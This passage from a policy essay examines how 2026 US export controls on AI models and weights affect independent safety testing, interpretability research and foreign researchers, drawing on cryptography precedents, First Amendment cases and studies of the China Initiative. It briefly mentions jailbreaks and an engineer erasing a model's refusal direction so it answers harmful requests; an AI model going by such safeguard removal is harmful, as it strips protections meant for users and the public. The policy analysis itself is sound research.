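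Britain had a minister with contacts in Washington who could raise the matter, but a private evaluator does not. If a company applied the same caution to Apollo Research, or to the British tester in the Boston group, the tester could not apply for a licence or ask an agency for an opinion, and might never learn that the government was involved. No report describes a company doing this, but such a refusal would be hard to detect because companies often turn down outside testers and rarely explain why.

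Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on access to models before release. They suggest that it put more effort into work that does not need such access, such as Inspect, its free testing software, and research into ways of verifying claims about AI systems. These projects are sensible, but if AISI moves staff to them because it expects Washington to interfere again, it will do less pre-release testing even if no one refuses it a model.

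## How far the earlier record applies to AI models

The earlier record is a fairly good guide to how controls would affect methods and attacks that researchers devise themselves, but a poor guide to what would happen if they lost access to a company's model. The cryptographers of the 1970s had invented the codes that the NSA wanted to keep secret. AISI was in a weaker position because it had nowhere else to get Mythos 5.1, so a request from the White House could disrupt British testing.

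### The cases compared

The table shows how each case relates to the four ways a control can reduce research. "None known" means there is no public evidence of a loss, which is only weak evidence that researchers did not censor themselves.

| Case | Prohibition | Delay | Over-compliance | Self-censorship | Evidence | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic cryptography, 1977–89 | Two secrecy orders | Grants and the RSA report | Xerox held back Merkle's paper | Two students gave up talks; one scientist refused a grant | Good: hearings, letters and interviews | Publicity; the voluntary review lapsed |
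| Encryption code, 1991–2000 | Licence demands for Snuffle and Karn's disk | Encryption in Debian and Linux | None known | Junger withheld publications | Good for the lawsuits, thinner elsewhere | Industry pressure, with help from lawsuits |
| Intrusion software, 2013–22 | None in the US until 2022 | HP left a contest in Japan | None known | Willcox limited whom he told | Mostly predictions, plus two cases | Exemptions and a licence exception |
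| Biological red-teaming | Unlicensed sharing of controlled answers | Companies complain but name no model | Jobs for US persons only | Feared, but none known | Weak: legal analysis and job notices | Still in force |
| Rules on weights, 2025–26 | None enforced | None known | None known | None known | Little beyond the rules themselves | US repeal; the Chinese draft is pending |
| June 2026 order | Two models closed to foreign persons | EU testing, by less than three weeks | Anthropic cut off everyone | None known | Strong on access, weak on lost research | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |
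| September 2026 request | None in law | AISI missed early tests of Mythos 5.1 | Possibly Anthropic's decision | None known | Press reports, partly anonymous | Reported reversal after British lobbying |

The cases span almost 50 years but include very few named people who censored themselves. More of the documented losses came from decisions by organisations that controlled money, equipment or access, such as Xerox, HP and Anthropic. Part of that difference may come from uneven reporting, since a company's withdrawal is more likely to make the news than a student's change of topic. Still, the difference suggests that anyone looking for harm to AI research should watch companies' decisions at least as closely as researchers' fears.

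These restrictions usually ended after somebody with influence objected, such as software exporters in 1999 or Anthropic's customers in June 2026. No final court ruling ended any of them. Independent evaluators have little influence of their own, so they would have more to fear from a narrow control that affected hardly anyone else than from one that also inconvenienced large companies.

### What researchers can make, copy or only borrow

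Bernstein could write Snuffle in a few pages, but a researcher who loses access to a leading closed model can't replace it by working harder. If each chip managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a university with 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 79 years to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the repealed US rule.

Researchers still make many of the things they need. An interpretability method is an idea that somebody can write down, so a control on it would probably fail for the same reasons that the NSA failed to stop papers on cryptography. A jailbreak is more like a software exploit. The researcher makes it herself, and the difficulty is explaining it to a foreign colleague or company without a licence. Microsoft's and VMware's evidence about bug reports therefore applies well to red-teaming, as do the doubts about how many reports would have stopped.

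Published weights resemble PGP in that nobody can recall the copies. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this point to argue that no good way to control open models has emerged. However, a language model soon falls behind the newest ones, whereas RSA was still worth studying 20 years after its publication.

Foreign suppliers can fill some of the gap, as OpenBSD did for encryption from its base in Canada. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the June order. They treat the release as a response to American policy, but only its timing and marketing could have been, since training such a model takes much longer than a day. They also report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61 per cent of the use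 of top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models.

GLM or Qwen may work as well as an American model for studying how language models in general represent deception, but an independent check on Claude requires Claude itself. This problem was less serious for encryption, because a cipher written in Calgary protected a message just as well as one written in California. Programmers could therefore move the work abroad without changing its purpose.

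### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

When a law restricts code, American courts ask whether the First Amendment covers the code and, if so, whether the government has a good enough reason for the restriction. In 2000 the Junger court treated all source code as protected expression. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, took a narrower view in February 2026.

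*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* concerned a state law against distributing files for 3D-printed guns to people who aren't licensed manufacturers. Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Krause rejected the Junger court's comparison of code to a musical score, because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something without expressing anything to anyone.

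The Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the result as a new five-factor test, under which a court should consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates. The judges did not apply the test to the gun files because the publisher, Defense Distributed, had not described them in enough detail. The publisher petitioned the Supreme Court for review in August, according to the Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

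Nearly all of these factors would count against a company that ships weights to a foreign data centre. The weights are numbers for a machine to process, and the company sends them so that the machine will run the model. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reached a similar conclusion. He pointed out that anybody with basic training can follow a short program, but the weights of the model it creates mean nothing even to an expert who looks at them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also treat sharing weights as conduct rather than speech.

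Interpretability research complicates this argument. Rozenshtein allows that people can make sense of weights through sophisticated computational analysis, which is what interpretability researchers do. If the Boston engineer erases the refusal direction in a controlled model and sends the altered weights to the tester in London, who wants to check her result, she could argue that she is communicating a scientific finding to someone able to understand it. Her claim is probably stronger than any an AI company could make, because Krause's test depends on the particular use.

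It might still fail. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it over and let someone take it apart, but a padlock doesn't become speech just because people can learn from it. Krause also discusses a 2001 case in which another appeals court accepted that programmers can communicate through code, even object code, but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the law applied to what the program did. The engineer's altered model would answer harmful requests for anyone who ran it, so the government could make the same argument against her.

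Some lawyers and campaigners disagree. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) told the Commerce Department that rules on open models would have to satisfy the First Amendment. One contributor to Lawfare, a law and policy site, argues that language models deserve the strongest protection because they are models of human expression. After the June order, EFF argued that restricting AI models raises the same free speech concerns as restricting encryption did, especially when officials act without clear standards. The complaint about standards seems the most promising, because Judge Fletcher had the same concern about the encryption rules. But a court would consider it only after deciding that the First Amendment covered the model.

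### Whether it protects using a model

Researchers who send questions to a model might have a stronger claim than those who want its weights. Rozenshtein compares them to video game players, arguing that the government couldn't ban a game merely because its object code isn't speech, since the ban would also deprive players of the expression in the game. He adds that most people use closed models or reach a model over the internet, so this claim wouldn't usually entitle them to the weights. It would therefore be more relevant to a control on remote use, like the June order, than to one on weights.

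Scholars disagree about how much protection AI outputs deserve. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says they are obviously expressive. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), a law review article, places them in categories that get less protection, such as the right to listen. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, courts would often apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule on outputs. Judge Richey used essentially the same test against Karn. A narrow rule against giving out instructions for weapons would probably survive that test, but a ban on every foreigner's use of a general-purpose model would be harder to defend.

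Even a favourable ruling might not help the people a nationality rule excludes. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Apollo Research or AISI could not easily sue. An American colleague would have to argue that the rule interfered with her own right to receive information.

A researcher or company punished for speaking out has a claim that doesn't depend on whether a model is speech. In *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), a federal court ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim over the Pentagon's sanctions against it. EFF, which supported the company, describes the sanctions as retaliation for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. The order concerns government purchasing, so it doesn't settle any question about export controls. But if officials used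 a licence decision to punish an evaluator for an embarrassing report, the evaluator's lawyers would cite it.

Congress could give information clearer protection than the courts have. The Harvard Law Review notes that the Berman Amendment, part of the main sanctions statute, bars controls on "informational materials". The statute that authorizes the EAR has no equivalent. Legion LegalTech invoked the amendment in its suit over the June order, but the judge never had to decide whether a model or its answers would qualify.

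### How much of the workforce is foreign

Foreign researchers do a large share of American AI research, though the usual figures don't show how many of them an export control would affect. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad, and they put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI companies at up to 70 per cent. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

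Such figures don't support the conclusion Graylin and Rosenwasser draw from them, that a ban on foreign nationals denies most of the companies' own engineers access to their best models. The June order exempted anyone with citizenship or a green card, and many people who were born or educated abroad have one or the other.

A closer measure is the number of people on H-1B visas, the usual temporary visa for skilled workers, because they normally count as foreign persons. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* identified 1,043 of them in AI jobs in its data for fiscal year 2024, mainly from job titles. The true number is probably much higher, since a "software engineer" at a large company may also work on AI. The count is also hard to convert into a share of the AI workforce, because the estimates of total US AI employment that the group lists range from about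 40,000 to 285,000, depending on the definition.

A nationality rule would probably affect academic safety research more than a company with the same proportion of immigrants, because students are less likely than employees to have green cards. Non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Some of them have green cards, but those who came to the United States for a degree usually don't.

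Fewer foreign researchers were coming to the United States even before the first control on access to a model. A Stanford report found that the number of AI scholars moving there had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the latest year alone, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. The number was therefore still at about 55 per cent of its 2017 level a year earlier, then dropped to 11 per cent. More scholars were still arriving than leaving. The June order can't have caused this decline, and anyone who measures the effect of later controls will have to account for whatever did.

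Researchers who have already settled in the US tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, 10 had gone to China and three had moved elsewhere. Carnegie found limited evidence that more talented researchers were staying in China instead of coming to the US, so a study of who leaves would miss much of the effect.

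### What the China Initiative did to research

The best measurements of chill come from a different kind of enforcement. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to only 77 cases before it ended in 2022. In the same period the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, asked universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign support. By July 2021 the disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists, but far more people changed their behaviour.

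Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent were avoiding new applications. The sample was not random, and worried scientists had more reason to answer, so the percentages probably exaggerate how common these feelings were.

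The same team also tracked scientists' moves using the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy. This is better evidence than intentions stated in a survey, but it can't show why people moved, and Chinese universities were also improving and recruiting in those years.

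*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with about 78,000 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. The logarithm of citations fell by 0.96 in the group with Chinese collaborators and by 0.87 in the other, partly because newer papers had had less time to be cited. The difference of 0.09 is a relative loss of about 9 per cent, and adjusting for differences between the scientists raised it to about 10 per cent.

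The number of medical and life science papers fell by only 2 per cent, so most of the measured loss was in citations. Some of that loss may reflect changes in readers' citation habits rather than in the research. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists in China began citing American work less after 2016. The pandemic may also have contributed, although the decline began in 2019. The 12 scientists interviewed by Jia and colleagues described lost funding and fewer Chinese students as well as fear, so not all of the loss was a chilling effect.

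Flynn and colleagues studied ethnically Chinese researchers across all the sciences in the United States, using names to identify them. These researchers' output fell by 8 to 11 per cent relative to comparable researchers, and they became 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. The declines also appeared among people investigators were unlikely to target, including probable Chinese Americans and scientists with no professional ties to China.

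This matters for export law because a rule can frighten citizens and green card holders even if it exempts them. But the decline began around 2016, before the main enforcement measures, and Flynn and colleagues attribute it mostly to perceived hostility. If they are right, careful drafting of an export rule would prevent only part of the harm.

The most recent study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), matched 6,926 American scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had collaborated only with colleagues in other countries. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of them were still publishing, against 95 per cent of the comparison group.

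They also changed topics more, and often did so before receiving any new grant, which suggests that funding wasn't their only reason. Changing topics helped many of them recover funding, but it did not help Asian scientists, people early in their careers, or those in the most politically sensitive fields. An interpretability student from China could belong to all three groups.

These studies measure the effects of years of criminal cases and funding investigations, which threaten a career more than losing access to one model does. They would greatly overstate the effect of an 18-day order, but they are the best available guide to the effect of a lasting control based on nationality. Very roughly, if the 38 per cent of top AI researchers with Chinese degrees produced 8 to 11 per cent less, the total output of all top AI researchers would fall by about 3 to 4 per cent. That loss would be hard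 to notice in a growing field, but serious for the researchers affected.

### The case that controls would do little harm

Companies already withhold the weights of their best models, so a rule against sending them abroad would stop very few existing projects. This is the strongest argument that export controls would do little damage, but it doesn't extend to remote use, and company policy could change. METR's access has grown, and a company that wanted to expand access for a Swiss university in the same way might find in a few years that the law prevented it. Each company's restrictions also apply only to its own models, so a red-teamer whom Anthropic bans can still test OpenAI's, whereas a general export control would block access to both.

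Defenders of controls can also point out that the 2026 restrictions lasted only weeks. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless describes the government's reasoning that if a jailbreak might release dangerous abilities, officials should stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. A brief pause does little harm to research if the warning proves false.

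This is largely correct as a description of what happened in 2026, but it is a weak forecast, since a better-targeted order would have fewer powerful opponents, and encryption controls lasted for decades. Even short interruptions can affect people's plans, because they show that government review before release does little to guarantee continued access. A doctoral student choosing a three-year topic might now prefer an open model that nobody can withdraw. That would be sensible, but if many students made the same choice, fewer outsiders would study the most widely used closed models. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

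Export controls could improve access for some researchers. Companies refuse to share weights partly because they fear theft and partly because they can't tell which outsiders are trustworthy. If the government defined what counts as a secure facility and vetted the people who worked there, a company could share more with less risk to itself. The repealed US rule's security conditions for foreign sites were the beginnings of such a system.

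An export licence permits a company to share a model but doesn't oblige it to, and the company's secrets would be as valuable to competitors after vetting as before. Better access would require a separate duty on companies, or a strong incentive such as favourable treatment in government contracts. A licensing system would also favour established testers such as AISI and METR over small research groups, and would let the government choose who checks the models it relies on. Licensing could plausibly improve access for a few established testers, but for academic interpretability research it would probably mean more paperwork and little new access.

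### What better-designed rules would leave uncovered

The least controversial remedy is to exclude published weights, as BIS did in its 2025 rule. This would protect most current interpretability research with almost no administrative work. It would not cover closed models or weights that a company shares only with selected researchers. It would also not protect a tester's transcripts, because according to Just Security, a model's answers can be controlled technology whatever BIS decides about weights. BIS might also narrow the exclusion as open models improve.

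BIS could also waive the deemed export rule for research staff. The 2025 waiver covered permanent employees, and extending it to students, fellows and visiting scholars would let the Chinese student in Boston examine controlled weights beside her American colleague. Companies would have less reason to sort staff by nationality, and there would be much less basis for Rozenshtein's worry that a control might scare off foreign talent. The waiver would not help the London tester, and the student would still need permission to take the weights home. It would also create a real security risk, because a government can pressure its citizens abroad or their families. Keeping the weights on a monitored server would reduce the risk of copying, but not the risk that someone passes on what she has learned.

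A licence exception for research would help people abroad as well. BIS already permits most exchanges of security tools without paperwork under License Exception ACE, which depends on how the tools will be used. A similar exception for AI might cover evaluation and interpretability research by anyone outside a short list of countries, provided that the researcher didn't try to build a competing model or attack real systems. Requiring the developer's consent would let a company exclude its critics, but without that requirement BIS would have to trust researchers' own descriptions of their work. A new "is informed" letter might also override the exception.

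A standing permission seems easy to justify for allied institutes such as AISI. Their governments can protect sensitive material and punish leaks, and the exception for cooperating government agencies already provides a model for biological defence. Such a permission could have kept AISI's access lawful in June. After the July incident, the US government could reasonably make it conditional on containment standards for tests without safeguards. The permission wouldn't cover Apollo Research or any university. It also wouldn't have helped in September, when the reported obstacle was an informal request rather than a licence requirement. To deal with such requests, the two governments would need to agree on a deadline for American testing, and companies would still have to be willing to share.

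People who report flaws need several kinds of protection. Export law should let them send a jailbreak to the developer and to government testers in any friendly country, as the 2017 exemption does for software vulnerabilities. Companies should promise, as some already do, not to close researchers' accounts. Researchers also need some assurance about what will happen after they report a flaw. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security site, the main failure in June was the lack of a trusted process for judging the claim and choosing a proportionate response. CEPA, a Washington think tank, similarly asks who decides that a threat is serious, on what evidence and by what procedure.

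Published criteria would answer some of those questions, and a short deadline for technical review would still let officials act quickly in an emergency. But these protections would apply only to reports of specific flaws. A researcher who wanted to discuss a general jailbreaking method with a foreign colleague would need the broader research exception.
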